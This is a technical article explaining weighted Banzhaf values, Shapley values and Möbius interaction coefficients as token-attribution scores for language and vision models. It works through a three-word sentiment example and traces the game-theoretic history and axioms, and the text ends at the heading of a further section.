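# Weighted Banzhaf values as token attribution scores, compared with Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices

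## Tokens as players: how a model output becomes a cooperative game

A weighted Banzhaf value scores one piece of a model's input by the average change it makes to the output when every other piece is present independently with a fixed probability p. The pieces can be the words of a film review, the parts of a prompt, or the small squares into which an image model divides a photograph. A positive score means the piece raised the output on average, and a negative score means it lowered it. Researchers use these scores to check which pieces a prediction depended on. The idea comes from the study of voting power, a part of cooperative game theory. Its best-known relative, the Shapley value, also comes from cooperative game theory and weights the same changes differently.

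Shapley and Banzhaf values are both defined on a game, which consists of a list of players and a number for every group of players. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes many explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which behavior of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results. The first two choices define the game, and Shapley and Banzhaf values are two ways to summarize it.

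### Keeping and masking tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens, four of them for the name. An image model receives patches instead. One common version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. From here on, a token means any unit of input that an analyst can keep or mask, whether a word piece, a whole word or a patch.

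Analysts choose these units to suit the job. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole words because it compares many models that split words differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" in two, while Qwen3-8B leaves it whole. For long documents, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with sentences and then breaks the interesting ones into phrases or words. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It merges neighboring patches into larger squares so that units from the image do not far outnumber those from the question. It also keeps the answer instruction and the chat template (the fixed wrapping of role markers around a user's message) in place on every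 run. Those parts still influence the answer, but they are not players and receive no score.

Masking a token usually means replacing its content with a baseline that represents missing content. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) define this for each position: position i keeps its original content if token i is in the set to keep, and otherwise takes the baseline's content. The baseline might be a special mask token, a vector of zeros, or a gray patch. An analyst can also mask a token without a baseline, either by deleting it and closing the gap or by switching off the model's attention to that position so that it doesn't affect the rest of the network.

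The choice among these methods affects how much accuracy a model loses. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five removal methods by removing 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers. Switching off attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentiment, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

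Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a current image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They masked the whole image and measured how far the model's answers diverged from those it gives with no image. Attention masking came closest, with a divergence of 0.37, against 1.38 to 3.27 for five alternatives such as blurred or blacked-out patches. The average score for reliance on text ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the method, but the ranking of the 100 test samples hardly changed (rank correlations with attention masking were at least 0.947). The masking method therefore affects the size of a score more than it affects comparisons between inputs. These correlations only compare whole samples, so the ranking of tokens within one sample could still change.

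### Turning an output into one number

A game also needs a single number for each masked input. For a classifier, the usual choice is a logit, the raw score of a class before the model converts scores into probabilities. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit of the class "positive" to explain the sentiment of a review.

Mindful Modeler points out that a language model is also a classifier, because it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the Krusty Krab question, the token "No" has a log-probability of about −1.02, or a 36 percent chance, and that log-probability can be the value to explain. Qin and colleagues prefer the log-odds of the correct answer token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is, for now, that token's probability.

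An answer of several tokens takes one more step. The analyst keeps the original answer fixed, masks parts of the prompt, and computes how probable that same answer still is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average over its ℓ tokens:

score = (1/ℓ) · Σ log P(answer token t | masked prompt, earlier answer tokens), summed over t = 1, …, ℓ

Kang and colleagues use the same quantity but call it negative log-perplexity, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses its exponential. None of these methods has the model write a new answer to the masked prompt. Nguyen (2026) insists on this distinction in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, because a new answer would belong to a different question. Some commercial models return only text, however, so the answer has to be regenerated. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer the masked prompt and measure how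 similar the new text is to the original, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

Models like CLIP already output a single number, a similarity score. The model turns the image into one vector and the caption into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Baniecki and colleagues mask parts of both the image and the caption and record that cosine.

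The value of a set of tokens can measure something other than the model's confidence or correctness. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measure how far the set moves the model toward the answer it would give from the text alone. A high value in their game is therefore a bad sign, and a token that helps the model answer correctly may well score below zero.

Even the scale used to measure the output affects token attributions. Nguyen explained the same generated tokens using their logits, log-probabilities and probabilities, on 120 short questions. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Nguyen used a gradient method rather than masking, so the figures do not carry over directly, but scale also matters for masking. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. Any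 score that averages such changes therefore depends on the scale used.

### The game and its size

Let N be the set of all n tokens. A coalition S is a set of tokens that stay in the input while the analyst masks the rest. The game v gives each coalition S the model's output score v(S). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) follows the textbook convention that v(no tokens) = 0. A model returns some score even for a fully masked input, so analysts who follow this convention subtract that score from every value. The subtraction doesn't change the differences between coalitions, on which all the scores below depend.

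Each token is either in or out, so n tokens make 2ⁿ coalitions, and each coalition is a separate masked input that requires its own run of the model. Three tokens make 8 coalitions and twenty make just over a million. A caption of 30 tokens with an image of 196 patches, a size that Baniecki and colleagues mention, makes about 10⁶⁸. That is too many to run or read, so practical methods work from a sample of coalitions, and the reader needs a summary such as one score per token.

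Most of these inputs are also unlike anything in the model's training data. Baniecki and colleagues note that masking many tokens makes images unrecognizable and captions ambiguous. This is a reason to expect problems from treating all coalitions alike, since more than 99 percent of the 10⁶⁸ coalitions just mentioned keep only about half the tokens (between 90 and 136 of 226).

It is debatable what exactly goes wrong on such inputs. Hase and colleagues grant that, however odd the input, v(S) correctly describes how the trained model responds when the analyst replaces some tokens. They object that v(S) can reflect things the analyst did not mean to measure. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction by masking, an analyst compares it with the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. That output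 depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings, so the explanation does too.

As a remedy, they add randomly masked copies of the inputs to the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. The remedy requires control over the training, and it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Some models already have a suitable baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points to masked-diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions and so learn to treat the mask token as a sign of missing information. Models that write from left to right, as most chatbots do, have no such trained baseline, but an analyst can still use the probability p in the weighted Banzhaf value to set how much heavily masked inputs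 count.

### A three-word example

Kang and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the sentiment from positive to negative. The example below uses only three of these words as players: "never", "fails" and "impress". Its numbers are invented sentiment scores, positive for praise and negative for criticism.

| Words kept (S) | Score v(S) | Möbius coefficient a(S) |
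|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 4 |
| never, impress | −1 | −2 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 4 |

The marginal contribution of a token i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in the score when i joins:

v(S+i) − v(S)

"Never" has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other two words, including the empty one. Added to the empty coalition, it lowers the score by 1, a contribution of −1. Added to "fails", it raises the score from −2 to 1, a contribution of 3. Added to "impress", it lowers the score from 2 to −1, a contribution of −3. Added to both, it raises the score from −2 to 3, a contribution of 5.

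The discrete derivative extends this to groups. For a pair of tokens i and j it is

v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

which is the amount by which the marginal contribution of i changes when j joins the coalition. It comes out the same if i and j trade places. With "impress" masked, the arrival of "fails" lifts the contribution of "never" from −1 to 3, so the derivative for the pair is 4. With "impress" present, the contribution goes from −3 to 5, and the derivative is 8. For larger groups the recipe repeats: Gevaert and Saeys define the derivative for a group by taking the derivative for all but one of its members and then measuring how that changes when the last member joins.

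So a discrete derivative still depends on which other tokens are around. The Möbius coefficient a(S) removes that dependence by taking the derivative for the group S with every other token masked. It is the effect that belongs to the whole of S and to none of its smaller subsets. Written out, it adds and subtracts the scores of all subsets T of S, with a sign that depends on how many tokens T lacks:

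a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For a single word this is just its score when it stands alone, since v(none) = 0. The pairs and the triple take a little arithmetic:

- a(never, fails) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4
- a(never, impress) = −1 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −2
- a(fails, impress) = −2 − (−2) − 2 + 0 = −2
- a(never, fails, impress) = 3 − 1 − (−1) − (−2) + (−1) + (−2) + 2 − 0 = 4

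Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of a coalition recovers the coalition's score. For the full input, the sum is −1 − 2 + 2 + 4 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 3. Qin and colleagues prove that this holds for all 2ⁿ masked inputs. They call the coefficients AND interactions, because a(S) enters the total only if every word in S is present. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning belongs to neither word. Here, the coefficient of 4 for "never" and "fails" reflects a similar effect, since each word is negative alone but together they form a compliment.

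The marginal contributions of "never" are sums of the same coefficients. When "never" is added to both other words, its contribution is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains it, −1 + 4 − 2 + 4 = 5. When it is added to "impress" alone, its contribution is only −1 − 2 = −3. Kang and colleagues report that, in the original sentence, methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although a reader would hardly take either word alone as praise. In the invented game, a single score for "never" combines −1, 3, −3 and 5, and whether it is positive or negative depends on how much each of the four counts.

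## The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the weighted family, 1946 to 1988

Combining the four marginal contributions of "never" into one score requires choosing a weight for each. Two ways of weighting them come from the study of voting and bargaining. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose measured a voter's power by how often that vote decides the result. His idea was largely forgotten until the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965, in an article called "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". The sociologist James Coleman reinvented it again in 1971.

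### Two averages of the same contributions

Banzhaf wanted to show that the voting rules of the board of Nassau County, New York, were unfair. In Banzhaf's account, six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three large members could pass a motion, but one large member could not, even with the votes of all three small members. The small members could therefore never change a result. A large member decided the result whenever exactly one of the other two large members voted yes, which happens in 16 of the 32 possible coalitions of the other five members.

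To treat this as a game, let v(S) be 1 if the members of S can pass a motion and 0 if they cannot. A marginal contribution of 1 then means a decisive vote. The Banzhaf value of a player is the plain average of its marginal contributions over all coalitions T of the other players. With n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so

Banzhaf value of i = Σ 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ · [v(T+i) − v(T)], summed over all coalitions T without i

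This comes to 1/2 for each large member of the board and 0 for each small one. In 1975 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the definition from votes to games with any numerical values.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked on a different problem: how much a player can expect from a game whose proceeds the players share. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order, and that each receives its marginal contribution on joining. The Shapley value is the average of that payment over all n! orders. In |T|!·(n−1−|T|)! of these orders, the players who join before i are exactly the members of T, so

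Shapley value of i = Σ |T|!·(n−1−|T|)!/n! · [v(T+i) − v(T)], summed over all coalitions T without i

On the Nassau board, a large member decides the vote when it is the second of the three large members to join. This happens in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. These values add up to 1, the value of a passed motion, whereas the three Banzhaf values of 1/2 add up to 1.5.

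For "never" in the three-word example, the two rules weight the contributions as follows.

| Other words kept (T) | Contribution of "never" | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| fails | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| impress | −3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| fails, impress | 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Weighted sum | | 4/3 | 1 |

The Shapley weights give every coalition size the same total, 1/n, and divide it equally among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf weights are the same for every coalition, so the sizes with the most coalitions get the most weight in total. This makes little difference with three tokens. With the 226 tokens of the image and caption that Baniecki and colleagues mention, almost all of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions that keep about half of the tokens, but only about 20 percent of the Shapley weight does. The single coalition with all other tokens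 masked counts as much toward a Shapley value as all of the roughly 10⁶⁶ coalitions of size 112 combined. Almost empty and almost complete inputs therefore noticeably affect a Shapley value but hardly affect a Banzhaf value.

### The axioms, and what replaces efficiency

Game theorists usually justify a choice of weights by listing properties, called axioms, that a scoring rule should have, and proving that only one rule has them all. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies one such set of four axioms.

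Linearity means that adding two games adds their scores, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its scores by that constant. Explaining the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative" therefore gives the same scores as explaining each logit separately and subtracting. Symmetry means that relabeling the players only relabels their scores, so two tokens with the same contribution to every coalition of the others receive the same score. The model can still be sensitive to word order, which affects the values v(S) themselves. The dummy axiom requires a score of C for any token that changes the output by the same amount C whatever other tokens are present, so a token that never changes the output scores 0. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all tokens) minus v(no tokens).

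The Banzhaf value satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency. In the example, the full input scores 3. The Banzhaf values of "never", "fails" and "impress" are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, while their Shapley values are 4/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which add up to 3.

Singling out the Banzhaf value requires another axiom in place of efficiency. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* (Carreras and Puente, 2017) states one candidate, the total power property, which requires the scores to add up to the sum of all players' marginal contributions to all coalitions, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. This identifies the Banzhaf value, but it does so by writing the Banzhaf total into the axiom, so it gives no new reason to want that total.

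Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used the more natural idea of merging two players into one. The merged player is present exactly when both originals are, so coalitions containing only one of them drop out of the game. A rule has 2-efficiency if the merged player's score always equals the sum of the two separate scores. Efficiency similarly guarantees that all the players' Shapley values add up to what a single player who replaced them all would receive.

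With only two players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same, because each gives weight 1/2 to both possible coalitions. Lehrer showed that 2-efficiency determines how the rule must continue from there to any number of players. The three-word example shows why. Each of the three possible mergers leaves a game of two tokens:

- merging "never" and "fails" gives a token with score 1
- merging "never" and "impress" gives a token with score 2
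- merging "fails" and "impress" gives a token with score 1

If each of these is the sum of two separate scores, then "never" must score (1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1, "fails" (1 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0, and "impress" (2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1, which are their Banzhaf values. The same arithmetic extends the result from three tokens to four, and so on.

Lehrer's main theorem assumes the dummy axiom, symmetry, additivity (the part of linearity about sums) and, instead of the equality, only that merging never lowers the joint score. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that this inequality already implies the equality. If the merged score is at least the sum of the separate scores in every game, this also holds in the game −v. Additivity reverses the sign of every score there, so in v the merged score is also at most the sum, and the two must be equal.

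Casajus also proves that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency are enough to determine the Banzhaf value, without symmetry or linearity. The proof adds auxiliary players to a two-player game, merges them in different pairs, and solves the resulting equations. Both axioms are needed, because a rule that gives every player 0 satisfies only 2-efficiency, and the Shapley value satisfies only the dummy axiom. The theorem covers games with arbitrary real values, such as model outputs, but Casajus gives a counterexample for yes-or-no games.

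The choice between the two values therefore depends on which sums should be right. Efficiency matters more for dividing a prediction among its tokens, so that a word can be reported as accounting for a third of it, than for measuring how much the output changes, on average, when a word is removed.

### The weighted family

The weights in both values are fixed in advance. In a weighted Banzhaf value the analyst sets them through the participation probability p, the independent chance of keeping each token other than i. A given coalition T comes up when all of its |T| members stay and the n − 1 − |T| remaining tokens go, so

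weighted Banzhaf value of i = Σ p^|T| · (1−p)^(n−1−|T|) · [v(T+i) − v(T)], summed over all coalitions T without i

The probability of keeping i itself does not appear, because every term already compares the input with i and the input without it.

At p = 1/2 every coalition has the weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and the formula gives the Banzhaf value. At p = 1 only the coalition of all other tokens has any weight. Li and Yu (2023) point out in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that this gives the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in output when one token is removed from the full input. At p = 0 only the empty coalition has any weight, and the score is the effect of the token by itself. For values of p between 0 and 1, the weight is concentrated on coalitions that keep roughly a share p of the other tokens. With 225 other tokens and p = 0.9, about 95 percent of the weight falls on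 coalitions that keep between 194 and 211 of them, so heavily masked inputs get almost no weight.

For "never", the weights of the four coalitions are (1−p)², p(1−p), p(1−p) and p². Its score is

−1·(1−p)² + 3·p(1−p) − 3·p(1−p) + 5·p² = −1 + 2p + 4p²

The same calculation gives −2 + 2p + 4p² for "fails" and 2 − 4p + 4p² for "impress".

| Token | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | p = 0.7 | p = 1 (leave-one-out) | Shapley |
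|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −0.04 | 1 | 2.36 | 5 | 4/3 |
| fails | −2 | −1.04 | 0 | 1.36 | 4 | 1/3 |
| impress | 2 | 1.16 | 1 | 1.16 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Sum | −1 | 0.08 | 2 | 4.88 | 11 | 3 |

The score for "never" changes from negative to positive near p = 0.31. Below that, it mostly reflects the word's effect in nearly empty inputs, where "never" is negative. Above it, the score mostly reflects inputs that also contain "fails", where "never" reverses a criticism. The score for "fails" changes sign at exactly p = 0.5, and the score for "impress" stays positive throughout. "Impress" ranks first below p = 0.5, and "never" ranks first above it. From p = 2/3 upward, "impress" ranks last.

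Each of these answers correctly describes a word's average effect under a different masking scheme, so a statement such as "the word 'never' made this review more positive" is incomplete without p. The total of the scores can also mean little. The leave-one-out scores add up to 11, although the whole sentence scores only 3, because removing any one of the three words destroys the effect that all three share, so each word's score includes that effect in full.

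No single p reproduces the Shapley column, because "never" reaches 4/3 at p ≈ 0.55, while "impress" reaches it only at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79. Carreras and Puente note that the Shapley value coincides with a rule of this kind only in two-player games, even if each player has its own probability. The Shapley value is an average of the weighted Banzhaf values, which can be seen from a function that Owen introduced in 1972.

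### Owen's multilinear extension

A game assigns a value to every coalition, in which each token is either in or out. Owen's multilinear extension assigns a value to partial participation too. Give each token i its own probability xᵢ and keep the tokens independently of each other. The extension f(x₁, …, xₙ) is the expected output:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of xᵢ over tokens in S) · (product of 1 − xᵢ over tokens outside S), summed over all coalitions S

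If every probability is 0 or 1, this is simply the value of one coalition. The function looks shorter in terms of Möbius coefficients. The effect a(S) enters the output only if all tokens in S stay, and the probability of that is the product of their xᵢ. For the example, write x, y and z for the probabilities of "never", "fails" and "impress". Then

f(x, y, z) = −x − 2y + 2z + 4xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz

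The numbers are those in the last column of the table that defined the game.

No variable appears squared, so f is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed. Its slope is its value at 1 minus its value at 0. For token i, this is the expected output with i included minus the expected output with i excluded, which is the expected marginal contribution of i. The weighted Banzhaf value of i is therefore the slope of f in the direction of i where every probability equals p. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, prove a more general result that also covers groups of players. In the example, the slope in the direction of x is −1 + 4y − 2z + 4yz. Setting y = z = p gives −1 + 2p + 4p², as before.

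The slope also shows what p does to the effects of groups:

weighted Banzhaf value of i = Σ p^(|S|−1) · a(S), summed over all sets S that contain i

A token's effect by itself always counts in full. A pair's effect is weighted by p, a triple's by p², and so on. A low p therefore suppresses effects that need many tokens at once, and p = 1 gives every member of a group the group's full effect.

The Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf value over all p from 0 to 1. Over that range, the weight p^|T|·(1−p)^(n−1−|T|) averages |T|!·(n−1−|T|)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight. With three tokens, (1−p)² averages 1/3, p(1−p) averages 1/6 and p² averages 1/3. The weighted Banzhaf value of "never", −1 + 2p + 4p², averages −1 + 1 + 4/3 = 4/3, which is its Shapley value. The weighted Banzhaf value multiplies each group effect a(S) by p^(|S|−1), which averages 1/|S|, so the Shapley value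 divides a(S) equally among the members of S. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) extends this description to a broader kind of interaction.

The same function shows why Shapley values add up to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens) and weighted Banzhaf values usually don't. Let g(p) = f(p, …, p) be the average output when the analyst keeps each token with probability p, so that g(0) = v(no tokens) and g(1) = v(all tokens). The slope of g at p is the sum of the slopes of f in all n directions, which are the tokens' weighted Banzhaf values at p. Integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives v(all tokens) − v(no tokens). Integrating each token's weighted Banzhaf value over the same range gives its Shapley value, so the Shapley values add up to that difference.

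The weighted Banzhaf values at a given p sum to the slope of g at that p, not to the total change in g from p = 0 to p = 1. In the example, g(p) = 4p³ − p has slope 12p² − 1. For p between 0 and 1, this equals the full score of 3 only at p ≈ 0.58. The matching p varies from game to game, so no fixed p makes the values sum to the full score in general.

### Every rule without efficiency is a mixture over p

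In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) studied which rules remain without the efficiency requirement. They dropped it because efficiency is a natural requirement for dividing a sum fairly, but not for describing what it is like to hold a certain role in a game. They kept linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom, and required that no player score below zero in a game where adding players to a coalition never lowers its value. They called the rules that satisfy these conditions semivalues.

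Their main theorem is that every semivalue is an average of weighted Banzhaf values over some probability distribution on p, and that each distribution gives a different semivalue. Choosing a semivalue therefore means choosing a distribution. Putting all the probability on one p gives the weighted Banzhaf value for that p. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, which is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

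One of their two proofs shows where the coin tosses come from. The axioms imply that a player's score is its expected contribution to a randomly chosen coalition, and symmetry implies that coalitions of the same size are equally likely. Because the rule has to work for games of every size, the random choice extends to an infinite supply of potential players. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events whose order does not affect their probabilities behaves as if someone first drew a number p at random and then tossed a coin with bias p for each event. Here, each event is whether a particular other player is in the coalition.

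Li and Yu state the requirement that a rule work for games of every size as a separate axiom, consistency, under which adding a player who never affects the outcome must leave the other scores unchanged. They describe a rule that looks reasonable for three players but fails this test. It averages a player's contributions only over the coalitions with exactly one other member. In the example, it would give "never" a score of (3 − 3)/2 = 0. It fails because no rule for four tokens with non-negative weights agrees with it whenever the fourth token is irrelevant. Consistency is a sensible requirement for text, since padding that the model ignores should not change the scores of the words around it. Some authors use "semivalue" more loosely. Carreras and Puente define it for a fixed number of players, as any rule whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition.

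Carreras and Puente report that, for a fixed number of tokens n, the weighted Banzhaf values at any n different settings of p form a basis for the semivalues, so every semivalue can be computed from them. The table above can be used to check this for the Shapley value. With three tokens, the Shapley value is one sixth of the score at p = 0, plus four sixths of the score at p = 0.5, plus one sixth of the score at p = 1. This gives (−1 + 4 + 5)/6 = 4/3 for "never", (−2 + 0 + 4)/6 = 1/3 for "fails", and (2 + 4 + 2)/6 = 4/3 for "impress".

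In games where adding players never lowers the value, some semivalues give scores that add up to at most a fixed multiple of v(all players), no matter how many players there are. A further theorem of Dubey and colleagues implies that these are exactly the semivalues whose distribution over p has a bounded density. The Shapley value's uniform distribution has a bounded density, and its multiple is 1, but a distribution concentrated on a single p has no bounded density. For example, in a majority vote among 101 people, a person's vote is decisive if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.08 when they vote by tossing fair coins. The 101 Banzhaf values therefore add up to about 8, although passing the motion is worth only 1. A model output that flips from 0 to 1 once more than half of 101 tokens are visible would give the same total. Comparing the sizes of weighted Banzhaf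 scores between short and long texts can therefore mislead, even when the outputs have the same range.

### What the probabilities stand for

Marichal and Mathonet credit the game theorist Philip Straffin with studying integrals of this kind for voting power, and use them to interpret both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Suppose each voter's probability of voting yes is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If all voters share the same probability, as might happen on a committee whose members all respond to the same public mood, the chance that a given voter is decisive is that voter's Shapley value. If the voters' probabilities are instead independent, that chance is the voter's Banzhaf value.

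Complete ignorance about separate probabilities is equivalent to tossing fair coins, again because f contains no squares. The slope for token i is linear in each of the other probabilities, so averaging over one of them gives the same result as setting it to its mean, 1/2. Marichal and Mathonet show that this works for any distributions with the right means. The argument fails when the tokens share one probability, because keeping one token then makes it more likely that the others stay. Two given tokens are both present with probability 1/4 when the coins are fair and separate, and with probability 1/3 when they share a bias drawn at random.

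This interpretation also applies to text, where the probabilities describe only how the analyst masks tokens. Shapley weights correspond to drawing a new masking rate for each input, so some inputs come out nearly empty and others nearly complete. Weighted Banzhaf weights correspond to using the same masking rate for every input.

Each token can also have its own probability. Carreras and Puente study rules that give every player its own probability, and illustrate them with a law firm of three founders and two interns that is considering a merger. The merger needs the votes of all three founders, and the interns' votes make no difference. A founder's score is the product of the other two founders' probabilities of voting yes. If the three founders' probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first two score 0.45 each and the third scores 0.81. Carreras and Puente use such scores to work out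 whom a rival firm would do best to bribe. Here it is the third founder, because securing that vote would raise the chance of a merger from 0.405 to 0.81. An analyst can use unequal probabilities to keep part of a prompt in place. If an instruction has probability 1, every other token is scored with that instruction present.

### Who named the family

The name "weighted Banzhaf value" has had two meanings. *Weighted Banzhaf values* (Radzik, Nowak and Driessen, 1997) appears to be the first paper to use it. There, the weights are positive numbers that an outside party assigns to the players to measure their importance, as in an older weighted Shapley value. These weights redistribute a total that stays equal to the sum of the ordinary Banzhaf values, whereas the participation probability p changes the total, from −1 to 11 in the example. The 1997 family also has a weighted form of 2-efficiency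 (Nowak and Radzik, 2000), which does not carry over to scores that depend on p.

Carreras and Puente trace the family with a common p to Puente's doctoral thesis of 2000, which called its members binomial semivalues. The version with separate probabilities has been known successively as multibinary probabilistic values, Banzhaf α-indices and multinomial values. In 2010 Marichal and Mathonet reached the same formulas by approximating a game with a simpler one, and they called the results weighted Banzhaf indexes, a name that machine learning researchers adopted. Li and Yu credit the discovery to Marichal and Mathonet and to a 2010 paper by Guoli Ding and colleagues, but the values with a common p were already among the semivalues that Dubey, Neyman and Weber classified in 1979, as the case of a distribution concentrated on one p.

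### Merging tokens

Suppose the analyst now treats "never fails" as one token. The new game has two tokens, with scores of 0 for neither, 1 for "never fails" alone, 2 for "impress" alone and 3 for both. The merged token adds 1 whether or not "impress" is present, so by the dummy axiom its attribution is 1 under the Shapley value and under the weighted Banzhaf value for every p.

The Banzhaf values of the two words were 1 and 0, which add up to 1, as 2-efficiency requires. Their Shapley values were 4/3 and 1/3, which add up to 5/3. To examine other values of p, we fix a coalition T of the remaining tokens and let D be the discrete derivative of i and j at T.

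With j absent, the contribution of i is v(T+i) − v(T). With j present it is larger by D. Since j is present with probability p, the expected contribution of i is v(T+i) − v(T) + pD, and likewise for j. Adding the two and using the definition of D gives

v(T+i+j) − v(T) + (2p − 1)·D

The merged token contributes v(T+i+j) − v(T). The sum of the separate scores therefore differs from the merged score by (2p − 1) times the expected value of D over the coalitions T, an average that game theorists call an interaction index. The sum equals the merged score in every game when p = 1/2, and otherwise only when the two tokens' average interaction is zero.

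For "never" and "fails", D is 4 without "impress" and 8 with it, so it averages 4 + 4p. The separate scores add up to −1.08 at p = 0.3, 3.72 at p = 0.7 and 9 at p = 1, while the merged score is 1 in each case. When two words reinforce each other, their separate scores add up to less than the merged score if p is below 1/2 and more if p is above 1/2.

The guarantee does not extend to groups of three. If the analyst merges all three words, the single remaining token scores 3, but the original Banzhaf values add up to 2. Merging in two steps works if the analyst recomputes the scores in between. After the first merger, "never fails" scores 1 and "impress" scores 2, which add up to 3. Before the merger, "impress" had a Banzhaf value of 1 and a Shapley value of 4/3, and it now scores 2 under both rules. Its contribution was 2 when it stood alone or was added to both other words, but 0 when it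 was added to only one of them. Merging "never" and "fails" removes the inputs that contain only one of those words, so the two zeros no longer count. The score of a word can therefore change when the analyst groups two other words, even if the model and the text stay the same.

Zheng and colleagues study this problem for words that a tokenizer divides, such as "raining" into "rain" and "-ing". They argue that disagreement between the scores of the parts and the score of the whole is unavoidable, and that an analyst should account for it instead of suppressing it. They define a separate score for a group, which counts only effects that involve every member of the group and takes the members' share of each. With Möbius coefficients as the effects, "never fails" would receive all of the pair's 4 and two thirds of the triple's 4, or about 6.7. The sum of the two Shapley values is only 5/3. It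 is lower by 5 because it also includes effects that contain just one of the two words, such as the −2 of "fails" alone. The group score measures how much the words contribute as a phrase, not how much the output changes when the phrase is removed, which here is 1.

An analyst can add the Banzhaf scores of two pieces to get the score of the word they form, such as the two halves into which Llama-2-7B splits "Elements". This works only if the rest of the text stays divided as it was. Each merger changes the scores of the other words, so if every word in a sentence consists of two pieces, adding the scores word by word does not give the scores that the words would receive in a game played with whole words.

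The scores of the pieces of a long word or name may not add up to the score it would receive as a single token. Suppose a name has k pieces, affects the output only when it is complete, and doesn't interact with the rest of the text. As a single token, its score would be its whole effect. The table shows the sum of its pieces' scores as a share of that effect, which is k·p^(k−1) for the weighted Banzhaf value.

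| Pieces | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 (Banzhaf) | p = 0.7 | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 1 |

Summing the Shapley values of the pieces gives the correct score in every row, because efficiency applies to any part of the text that does not interact with the rest. Summing the Banzhaf values is correct for two pieces but loses half of the effect of a four-piece name such as "Krusty Krab". When the pieces interact with words elsewhere in the sentence, as "never" and "fails" do with "impress", the Shapley guarantee no longer holds, and only the Banzhaf guarantee for pairs does. An analyst who wants scores for words of more than two pieces, or for p other than 1/2, has to mask whole words instead of pieces, as Qin and colleagues do.

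## Measuring interaction between players, 1972 to 2006

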